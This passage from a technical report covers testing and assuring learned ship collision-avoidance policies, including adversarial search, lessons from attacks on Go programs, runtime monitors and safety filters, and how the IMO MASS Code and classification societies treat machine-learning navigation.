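In each round of training, the program creates 16 scenarios with random starting positions. For each one, an optimiser tries up to 320 variations of the other ship's steering and speed changes to find one in which the current policy breaks a rule. The other ship has to obey its own rules, so a violation is the policy's fault.

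The search also has to avoid runs in which the ships never come near each other, which satisfy every rule because the rules apply only to encounters. The program therefore first steers the ships into an encounter, and only then looks for a violation. It adds the resulting scenarios to a pool of 1,024 on which the policy trains, and discards the oldest to make room.

Müller and colleagues compared three optimisers with a baseline policy trained on random scenarios. They chose the training settings that suited the baseline best and used them for all four, which if anything favoured the baseline. The table gives average percentages over ten training runs.

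| | Baseline | Trained with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: reached the goal | 75 | 44–47 |
| Random scenarios: had an encounter | 21 | 33–38 |
| Random scenarios: complied, if there was an encounter | 78 | 89–90 |
| Random scenarios: complied, counting all scenarios | 96 | 96–97 |
| Search scenarios: complied, if there was an encounter | 36 | 72–73 |

Compliance within encounters clearly improved, but the policies trained with a search also got into more encounters. As a result, the share of all random scenarios that contained a violation fell only slightly, from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent. These policies also reached their goal much less often. The time limit may partly explain this. The goal was 8 to 12 kilometres away, and a ship at 10 metres per second, the top of the range the reward favoured, can cover only 12 kilometres in a 20-minute scenario, which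 leaves little time for a detour.

Müller and colleagues took the scenarios for the harder test from the training pools, mixing the three optimisers, the ten runs and different stages of training, so many of the scenarios had been aimed at unfinished policies. They did not run a new search of any kind against the finished policies. A new search could be considerably more effective, as it was against the modified collision-avoidance system that turned to port. Even on the older scenarios, the retrained policies broke a rule in more than a quarter of encounters. To guarantee compliance, Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard when the policy is in use, with a fallback controller that takes over if the policy proposes an action that breaks the rules.

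### Patches for Go programs

Researchers have put programs that play the board game Go through many more rounds of attack and repair. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. It won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that played far better than any human, although the adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

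KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that the attack had produced. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94 per cent of games, even without looking ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training a defender, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type used in chatbots. A program looks further ahead when it makes more "visits", and KataGo needs only about 64 per move to outplay humans.

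| Defence | New adversary's wins | KataGo's or defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

These four adversaries all used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary found a different weakness in KataGo's December 2023 network, which gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

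The defences did work well against attacks the networks had trained on, and they increased the computing power needed for new attacks. After the nine rounds, for example, a separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, training this adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used on the defender.

Tseng and colleagues also found that the defender kept its old fixes, because its training data still included games from every earlier round. In the maritime study, by contrast, with 16 new scenarios per round, each scenario leaves the pool after 64 rounds. Nothing in the training then stops the policy from forgetting what it learned from that scenario.

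The patches may have failed because the weakness is much broader than any one attack. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, explained that ring-shaped groups vary in size, in the gaps they enclose, in how they connect and in what surrounds them, in a huge number of combinations. These combinations rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, and each adversary probably finds one or two of the flaws and then stops searching.

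KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights but gives no results against trained adversaries. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable, so the switch to transformers alone is no reason to assume that the problem is gone.

A learned policy should be easy to make robust in Go, because the rules are exact, an opponent has few legal moves, and the programs play far better than people. If patches fail there, a ship's developers should not close a row just because the retrained policy passes the encounter that exposed the failure.

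The adversaries' win rates have no equivalent at sea. The adversaries could query the network about any position and played enormous numbers of practice games against it, while few smugglers will have a copy of own ship's policy. Ordinary crews are not trying to cause a collision, so a weakness that appears only in a very rare encounter may never matter. A ship can also have protection outside the network.

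This kind of protection has also worked in Go. An early attack exploited KataGo's habit of passing too soon, and the researchers stopped it with a hand-written rule that forbids passing while useful moves remain. The rule works regardless of how the network learned the habit. However, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack still won 96 per cent of games despite the rule. Nobody has found a similarly simple rule against the ring attack, but engineers can state the main hazard at sea as a distance.

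### A monitor and a backup controller

The Simplex architecture is a common design for this kind of protection. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a capable but not fully verified main controller, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when a violation is imminent. Like the independent DCPA alarm, the monitor does not need a list of what could cause a violation.

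The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if switching to the backup in that state would keep the system within its safety limits from then on. In the crossing, suppose the backup turns 30 degrees to starboard and own ship must stay at least 500 metres from the other ship. If the policy holds its course, the situation is recoverable for the first 106 seconds. If the backup may turn 60 degrees, this time rises to about 215 seconds. These figures again ignore the time a real ship needs to turn, so the monitor would have to switch sooner in practice.

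The monitor must also not return control to the policy too early. After the turn, the predicted passing distance is safe, so a simple monitor would hand control back, and the policy might turn north again and recreate the danger. The backup should keep control until the westbound ship has passed.

Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which is only practical if that controller is simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. Before accepting a command, the system checks that the backup would still have a safe plan afterwards. If not, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft.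 On a ship, the plan's safety would depend on how accurately the system predicts where other ships will go.

### Filtering the policy's commands

A predictive safety filter makes a smaller correction than a switch does. It applies the action closest to the policy's choice that keeps a predicted safe path available. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, used one with a learned ship policy. At each step, the filter plans N actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ (with n = N) and the states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that would follow. If the policy proposes the action u_L, the filter solves

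minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖²

subject to these conditions:

- x₀ is the ship's present state.
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), where f is a model of how the ship moves.
- Every action is one the engines and rudder can carry out.
- Every state is safe, which includes keeping the required distance from obstacles.
- The last state, xₙ, lies in a terminal safe set, from which some controller can keep the ship safe indefinitely.

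The ship carries out only u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new state. The norm includes weights that set the penalty for changing each part of the command. Vaaler and colleagues penalized changes to thrust much more heavily than changes to steering, so their ship tends to steer around an obstacle instead of slowing down.

In the crossing, suppose the filter can change only own ship's course, by at most 60 degrees, and the policy keeps choosing north. For about 215 seconds the filter changes nothing, because a later turn would still leave 500 metres. At that point, holding course any longer would remove the last safe path, so the filter orders the full 60 degrees. In simulations by Vaaler and colleagues, the filter also acted only at the last moment. A westbound officer following the five-minute limit used earlier to test the stand-on rule would have had to take avoiding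 action three minutes before the filter acted.

The filter must also predict far enough ahead. Vaaler and colleagues' filter predicts 25 seconds ahead, which suited a simulated model ship at 1:70 scale. A filter that checked only the next 25 seconds of the crossing would not detect a breach of the 500-metre limit until 84 seconds before the collision. By then, a 60-degree turn would leave only about 355 metres of separation.

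The formula doesn't distinguish between port and starboard either. A 60-degree turn to either side would leave the same distance and be equally close to the policy's choice. Engineers therefore have to add the COLREGs as further conditions. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) restricted a learned policy to actions that a program had verified against formal traffic rules, and added an emergency controller for encounters with ships that break them. The policy complied with the rules in critical encounters, while policies trained with safety only as part of the reward did not always do so.

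### Tests with numbers

Vaaler and colleagues tested trained policies in simulation with and without the filter. They used three kinds of random scenario, with 100 of each. The policy alone avoided collisions in 98, 96 and 95 per cent of them, and the filtered policy avoided collisions in all of them. The comparison slightly favours the filter because it had access to the speeds of other ships and the policy did not. In 300 harder runs with terrain and recorded traffic from the Trondheim Fjord, the filtered policy collided three times. In one part of the fjord, the policy alone collided in 17 per cent of runs and the filtered policy in none.

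They traced one of the three collisions to a ship that turned towards own ship when the filter had predicted that it would go straight. The terminal safe set does not help in such a case, because it protects own ship only from obstacles at the positions predicted for the end of the 25 seconds. The filter also stopped some runs among densely packed islets from reaching the goal, because the required distance ruled out passable routes.

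A policy can become dependent on its filter. Vaaler and colleagues trained several policies with the filter on and tested them with it off. A policy penalised for approaching obstacles avoided collisions in 99 per cent of runs, but one trained without that penalty did so in only 23 per cent. Developers should therefore also test the policy alone, or they may not notice that the filter is preventing most of the collisions.

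Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, tried a related filter on real boats. It limits how fast a boat may approach the edge of the safe region. If d is the distance to another vessel and r the minimum distance allowed, let h = d² − r². The filter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the vessels are to the limit, the more slowly they may approach it. The filter also assumes that the other vessel will make the worst move it can. With r at 500 metres and an illustrative α of 0.01 per second, this filter would start to alter own ship's course after about 78 seconds of the crossing. If it trusted the westbound ship to hold its course, it would wait until about 117 seconds.

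Conventional software steered up to four simulated boats at the same time across a circle 64 metres wide. In 100,000 encounters with COLREGs behaviours alone, there were 34 collisions (closer than 3 metres) and 929 near misses (closer than 10 metres). With the filter added, there were no collisions and 13 near misses. The filter alone also prevented every collision, but the boats travelled 25 per cent further than on a clear run, compared with about 5 per cent further when both were used. On the water, three uncrewed boats of different sizes then spent an hour crossing paths with a crewed boat whose driver deliberately ignored some of the rules, and all of them avoided one another.

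This is good evidence that such a filter works on real hardware, but it does not show that the filter's mathematical guarantee holds exactly in practice. The filter's limit was 15 metres, so all 13 near misses broke it. Paine and colleagues explain that wind, current or a crowded start can leave no safe command, and the filter then relaxes the limit as little as possible. Their proof also assumes that the controlled boat can move out of the way at least as fast as the other can approach, which would be false against a hostile vessel twice as fast. They have used the filter with learned behaviours in other trials and report that the supervisors felt less stress, but they give no collision figures for those trials.

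### Choosing a safe fallback at sea

A road vehicle or a factory robot can often just stop, but a ship cannot stop quickly and may be less safe once it has. Suppose own ship needs 600 metres and 200 seconds to stop. To stay 500 metres from the westbound ship, it must begin stopping within about 150 seconds, which is earlier than it would need to begin a 60-degree turn. If a third ship is following 1,500 metres behind at the same speed, the gap will have shrunk to 900 metres when own ship stops, and the third ship's officer will then have 150 seconds to avoid it. Own ship would be drifting with little ability to steer, so stopping in a busy traffic lane can lead to several dangerous encounters instead of one.

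Turning toward shallow water or another vessel is also unsafe. Engineers need several fallbacks for different waters, and a rule for choosing between them that relies only on equipment that still works. For instance, a fallback that needs radar to find a clear direction is useless if the radar has failed. Slowing down early, while there is still room to steer, may be better than a full stop.

Calling an operator uses up some of the same time. If a remote operator needs 60 seconds to understand the situation before ordering a 60-degree turn, the alarm in the crossing must sound within 155 seconds. The problems of human supervision that Zhang and colleagues list in their review of interfaces for autonomous ships include mode confusion, in which people misjudge what the automation is doing, and the pressure of a sudden takeover. The ship therefore needs a fallback that it can carry out if nobody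 answers.

### Failures of the monitor itself

The monitor and the policy may share a faulty sensor. Suppose the westbound ship's AIS report freezes as in the earlier example, and the monitor sounds an alarm whenever the DCPA is below 500 metres. The alarm correctly sounds at first, but after 118 seconds the calculated DCPA rises above 500 metres and the alarm stops, although the danger remains.

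Functional diversity also helps here. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes using different kinds of sensors as well as different algorithms. A monitor with its own radar would not be misled by the frozen report, though both systems could still miss a small wooden boat in rough water.

A Simplex design's guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup run correctly. Engineers can check this with an FMEA, because both are small conventional programs with known inputs and outputs.

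| Failure mode | Effect in the crossing | Detection and safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor uses an old position | Alarm stops after 118 seconds | Check on the age of reports, separate radar | Freeze the AIS report |
| Monitor program stops | No protection, though the ship sails normally | Timer that alerts the operator | Stop the program |
| Monitor raises a false alarm | Backup makes an unnecessary turn | Comparison with a second sensor | Add false radar echoes |
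| Switch stays with the policy | Backup's order never reaches the autopilot | Comparison of ordered and actual heading | Block the switch |

The second and fourth failures could stay hidden for months, like a fault in a standby generator, so the crew should trigger the monitor at regular intervals. Engineers should also use the search methods here. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes setting the monitor's thresholds from failures observed in testing, so developers could use those failures for more than retraining.

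A well-tested monitor can greatly reduce the testing that a policy needs. If the policy completes 3,000 encounters without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the monitor and backup then handle 300 dangerous situations without a failure, they probably fail in fewer than one in 100. If the two fail independently, the ship would fail in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. Supporting that claim without the monitor would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Testers can create the 300 situations deliberately, for example by replacing the policy with a program that holds its course. But they need to include the kinds of situation that the real policy would cause, and a retrained policy may cause different ones.

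## What approval rules ask for

Before own ship can carry cargo commercially, a government has to accept the evidence that the ship is safe. The main international guide to that decision is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in use since 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary for now, so each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) decides whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, government ships on non-commercial service, and passenger ships, including the Japanese ferry that entered service as an autonomous vessel.

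The IMO wants autonomous ships to reach the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but does not specify a corresponding failure rate. An owner who could show that the policy fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 would still have to persuade the flag state that this is as good as a human crew.

IMO sets goals and leaves the technical solution to the designers. For collision avoidance, the navigation system should be able to follow the COLREGs, alter course or speed in good time, and avoid creating another intolerable risk. The last requirement would rule out a starboard turn into the path of an overtaking ship. IMO gives no figure for a timely turn, so the owner would have to propose one, such as starting a 30-degree turn while the TCPA is at least 228 seconds. The designers of a policy that sometimes departs from the COLREGs, like Lin and colleagues' controller, would have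 to justify those departures.

### Five steps to a certificate

The company seeking approval first agrees with the flag state on how to judge the ship. They then work through five steps, which may overlap.

In the first step, preliminary design, the company writes a concept of operations. This document describes the ship, the functions that software will perform, who will supervise them and from where, and the conditions in which the ship may operate. A high-level risk assessment identifies the functions that matter most for safety.

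The second step is approval of the preliminary design. The company submits a full risk assessment, a list of the tasks assigned to people and to software in normal and emergency situations, an analysis of where the ship departs from existing rules, and a test plan. By this point, the design should be definite enough for both sides to set testable performance criteria.

Testing is the third step. The company sends the flag state its test procedures before each test and a report afterwards. The results may require changes to the design or the plan. At this stage, the ship may start work under a provisional certificate, limited to a stated period and area, with extra safeguards. The flag state can issue this certificate before any full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted the simulation results.

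The fourth step is final approval. The company links its evidence to the items in the test plan and proposes what surveyors should check in future. After an initial survey, the ship receives a certificate valid for up to five years. The fifth step is operation, with surveys every year.

This order is a problem for a learned controller because the company has to write the test plan before anyone knows where the policy fails. The company could commit to a search method, the ranges it will search, the number of runs and a definition of failure, such as passing within 500 metres. That would be a better plan than a fixed list of encounters, and the flag state could hold the company to it whatever the search found.

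### Three kinds of hazard

The company chooses its own risk assessment methods. IMO refers to STPA, RBAT, IEC 61508 and a general international standard on risk assessment techniques, but doesn't recommend one over another. The assessment should cover random hazards, such as a failed rudder-angle sensor, as well as systematic and systemic hazards, which RBAT also distinguishes. Own ship would have a systematic hazard if nobody had checked which crossings the policy trained on. IMO's definition of a systemic failure includes "unforeseen interactions" between parts of a system, which would cover a monitor that hands control back to the policy too early.

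IMO also wants the assessment to cover both single failures and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. Safeguards should be mainly independent of one another, more numerous where the risk is higher, and tested to confirm that they work. This favours adding a separate monitor and backup controller over training the policy further. IMO asks for redundant subsystems that keep functions working through systematic and systemic failures as well as broken components, so a second computer running the same policy would not be enough.

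### No provision on machine learning

The MASS Code does not contain the terms "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" or "neural network", or any provision on retraining a model. The word "training" in the Code always refers to people. IMO intended the Code to be technology-neutral, so the omission does not bar learned controllers. IMO (2026) described the ships as "AI-enabled" when it announced the Code.

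A learned policy is therefore subject to eight general software principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. Several are straightforward to apply. Controllability means that operators can understand what the software is doing and take over in time. Reliability and robustness require testing throughout the software's life, which suits a policy because the traffic it encounters may change.

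Explainability is harder to satisfy. IMO wants software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes", and a strict flag state might take this to mean that the developers must explain why own ship turned when it did. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a large network. But IMO describes the purpose as giving the relevant staff an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with data sources and methods that an auditor can examine. On that reading, the developers could comply by documenting the simulator, the reward, the training runs and the test results. This reading is more practical, but it would allow approval of a policy whose individual decisions remain unexplained.

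The principle on bias is a single sentence that does not define bias. It might cover a steering policy that handles large ships well and fishing boats badly because fishing boats were rare in training, but two flag states could easily disagree about whether it does.

### Failures nobody foresaw

Many of the Code's provisions work only if somebody has anticipated the problem. Others could catch a failure that no one had thought of.

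| Provision | What IMO asks for | Must someone foresee the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational envelope | Limits within which the ship is safe, including in "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states | Yes |
| Fallback states | Predefined responses to failures or conditions identified at the design stage | Yes, to decide what triggers them |
| Systemic hazards | Assessment of flaws that include unforeseen interactions | No, but analysts still have to find them |
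| Test plan | Tests with "incorrect and unexpected inputs" | Partly, because testers choose the inputs |
| Override | A simple means of taking over navigation, independent of the system it overrides | No, provided someone notices in time |

The fallback states matter most here because they are meant to protect the ship when normal operation fails. Each system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work, and should be able to detect when it has left that domain. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope. IMO says the ship is in a degraded state if one system leaves its domain but the ship can continue safely. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, and IMO wants more than one independent fallback available where the risk assessment shows a need. If the fallback also fails, the crew or operators turn to a contingency plan.

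All of this depends on the ship crossing a set limit. Suppose own ship's policy turns at 2,000 metres, and the company has defined the policy's design domain by wind, waves, visibility and the number of ships nearby. On a calm, clear day, a westbound ship approaches at 9 metres per second. Own ship has crossed no limit, so it stays in normal operation, turns as usual and passes at about 360 metres. The policy has failed inside its design domain without triggering a fallback.

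The company could exclude ships that fast from the domain, but only after testers had discovered the weakness. It would be better to write the outcome into the envelope. For example, own ship could enter a fallback state whenever the DCPA is below 500 metres and the TCPA is under three minutes. In the standard crossing, this would leave about a minute before a 60-degree turn became too late. IMO allows such a limit, since the envelope may include any factor with a significant impact on the ship's operation. The company would not need to know why the policy had failed to turn, although the fallback would still depend on a sensor detecting the other ship.

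Human oversight is the other general safeguard. Every ship under the Code has a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board. Crew and remote operators should always be prepared to take over and have "ample time" to do so. A company that relies on this safeguard should test the operator and the alarm together, to show that the alarm sounds early enough.

### Unexpected inputs and full-scale tests

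The test plan should also cover unexpected sequences and timing of inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states. Testers can directly inject an incorrect input such as a frozen AIS report, but a correct input, such as a ship approaching at an unusual angle, may also be one the developers did not expect. This gives flag states good grounds to ask for falsification or a trained opponent, though IMO names neither and does not set a number of tests.

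IMO accepts simulation as part of the evidence and recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". If a ship had ten relevant encounters a day for three months at sea and handled all 900 correctly, the company could claim only that its failure rate is below about one in 300. A simulator can run far more encounters but may miss failures, so the evidence has to come from both.

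The Code does not specify how long the full-scale tests should last or how varied the encounters should be. A company could therefore offer a short demonstration in quiet water, and it would be up to the flag state to refuse it.

Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a professional group on autonomous ships, describes this gap in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. Engineers still have to work out which measurements define the edge of the design domain, how a vessel can detect that it is nearing that edge, and what evidence would show that its fallback is safe. Talbot supports the goal-based approach and considers these proper questions for the profession to answer. But if every supplier, regulator and classification society answers them separately, the industry could end up with incompatible standards. Talbot wants a shared method for tracing each requirement to the evidence for it and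 the people responsible for providing and accepting that evidence.

### When a software update needs a new survey

IMO asks for an additional survey after a major modification to an autonomous system. Its examples include software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. A retrained policy might not obviously qualify. The new network could accept the same inputs, choose from the same eighteen heading commands, contain no security flaw and never crash, yet turn late for ships that the old one handled well.

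The examples of major modifications are not exhaustive, so a flag state could still count retraining as one. It could also require a new risk assessment, but the Code's provision on changes during operation applies when a change alters the concept of operations. Retraining might not change own ship's concept of operations, because the policy would still choose headings in the same waters. IMO asks the company to re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, but rereading that document would not reveal a new failure in the retrained policy.

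Even when the provision applies, the company only has to repeat the part of the assessment that the change affects. This works well for a new cooling pump, but when a network is retrained, nobody can say in advance which encounters the change will affect.

The company and the flag state can close this gap themselves. At final approval, the company proposes the surveys for each system, and the record attached to the certificate has a place to list them. The two could agree that any change to the network's weights requires a rerun of the old encounters, a new search for failures and a survey before the ship sails with the new version.

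Annual surveys are a weaker check. They include an inspection of operational records, but owners only have to keep the detailed logs for 30 days. If an owner kept them no longer, a surveyor would find about 300 encounters on a ship that has ten a day, too few to detect a fairly rare failure.

### How good is the risk assessment?

In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Floris Goerlandt, who studies maritime risk at Dalhousie University in Canada, criticised the September 2024 draft because it called for suitable methods without considering which ones suit autonomous ships. Goerlandt argues that FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and event trees treat an accident as a chain of events, so they fit poorly where many people and organisations influence one another through feedback. Goerlandt prefers STPA and a related method that examines what happens when communication between people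 or systems breaks down.

The second criticism was that the draft set almost no standard for the quality of the assessment, beyond suggesting that people with relevant expertise carry it out. Research shows that different teams can find different hazards and rate the same risk differently. Goerlandt warned that a poor assessment could give false assurance, and suggested adopting existing quality checks, such as one from the Society for Risk Analysis.

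The adopted Code partly answers the first criticism by referring to STPA and RBAT, but it leaves the choice of method open. According to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, published by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the association is developing a recommendation on assessment techniques suited to the complexity of these ships. This work addresses the same gap, though it is not a direct reply to Goerlandt.

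The second criticism still largely applies. The adopted text again specifies "personnel with relevant expertise", now as the flag state requires, and refers to older IMO guidance on design teams. The company must also agree the form of the results with the flag state and test whether its safeguards work. Those tests could show that the team overrated a safeguard, but they could not reveal a hazard the team never listed.

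The second criticism is more serious for a learned controller. The evidence that STPA finds more than FMEA is mixed, and the team's judgement matters with either method. The team has very little past experience to draw on when analysing the policy. A quality check would help reviewers see whether the analysts had considered late turns, but it would not identify the encounters that cause them.

### The road to binding rules

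IMO plans to use the voluntary Code to gather experience before making the rules compulsory. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed to an "experience-building phase" in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The phase still has no agreed framework because the committee next meets from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). The working group's draft tasks for that session include designing a reporting template and specifying a shared data store.

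IMO expects to develop the compulsory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In May, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

The design of the reporting template could matter more for learned controllers than the dates. Suppose 100 ships use the same policy and each has ten relevant encounters a day. They would have 30,000 encounters in a month, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 if none went wrong. But the claim holds only if owners report every encounter, not just the accidents, and identify the exact version of the network. They should also report each time a monitor or operator steps in, since those interventions hide failures of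 the policy. Some delegations want standard reporting that is not too burdensome, and software could collect most of this data automatically.

### What classification societies add

Classification societies often certify ships on behalf of flag states. Kasimatis explains in DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that flag states and these societies will continue to approve projects case by case, and that the societies' own frameworks turn IMO's goals into evidence for a particular ship. IACS considers the lack of specific hardware and software requirements the main barrier to autonomous ships, because nobody can clearly define the tests without them.

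Two societies have published AI guidance that partly fills this gap. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is the more specific of the two on learned software. It covers data quality, model design and evaluation, validation, monitoring, maintenance, and the reassessment of risk and bias. It also defines retraining and reinforcement learning, which do not appear in the MASS Code, and uses the Code's vocabulary of envelopes, design domains and fallback states.

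However, it excludes the integration of a learned system into a larger one, and some of own ship's most dangerous failures involve the policy's connections to the fusion software and the autopilot. Many of the definitions also concern datasets and labels, so they suit a network that recognises ships in pictures. An assessor of a policy trained in a simulator would need to examine the simulator and the reward instead.

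DNV's framework, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), describes how to build confidence that an AI-enabled system as a whole will meet expectations. A newer DNV position paper (2026) recommends modelling how the AI interacts with people, equipment and surroundings, because some risks cannot be found by examining the AI alone. Developers should then link each safety claim to evidence and assumptions that others can check. For example, they might claim that own ship keeps 500 metres from other vessels, and support the claim with simulated encounters, sea trials and monitor tests.

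DNV also argues that a single approval is not enough, and recommends real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. When it launched its guidance on industrial AI, DNV warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. That is true of a system that keeps learning in service, but a policy with frozen weights does not change between updates, although the traffic around it might. DNV sells assurance services and would benefit from continuous checks, but there are strong technical reasons to repeat the checks after every retraining.

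An owner would benefit most from using Bureau Veritas' guidance for developing the network and DNV's for integrating it into the ship. Both offer general principles, which do not replace an agreed number of encounters or an acceptable failure rate.

Other work is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Marine Link's *Classification News* reported that Lloyd's Register and the Indian company Sagar Defence Engineering had agreed to develop ways of certifying autonomous systems. In November 2025, Marine Link reported that DNV had given approval in principle, an early endorsement of a design, to a controller from the shipbuilder Austal. That controller manages the connection between a vessel's machinery and its autonomous navigation system, so the approval does not show that DNV had accepted a learned policy for navigation.

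### Rules for naval vessels

Navies need their own rules because the MASS Code excludes warships. In the United States, the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI leaves out reinforcement learning. Armed vessels also come under DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 version calls for realistic tests against adaptive opponents, and for retesting if machine learning changes how the system operates. The directive is much clearer about learned behaviour than the MASS Code is, but it does not apply to unarmed vessels.

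The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout its life, including in robotic and autonomous systems. British defence projects also rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. DNV similarly advises linking claims to evidence. The stated environment is the weak point of a safety case for a learned policy, because the policy may fail in an ordinary-looking encounter within that environment.

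Outsiders can learn little about how these rules worked in practice in 2026. The US Navy would not name the model it deployed with a carrier strike group in October, so nobody outside the Navy can compare the vessel's test evidence with what a cargo ship's owner would have to submit.
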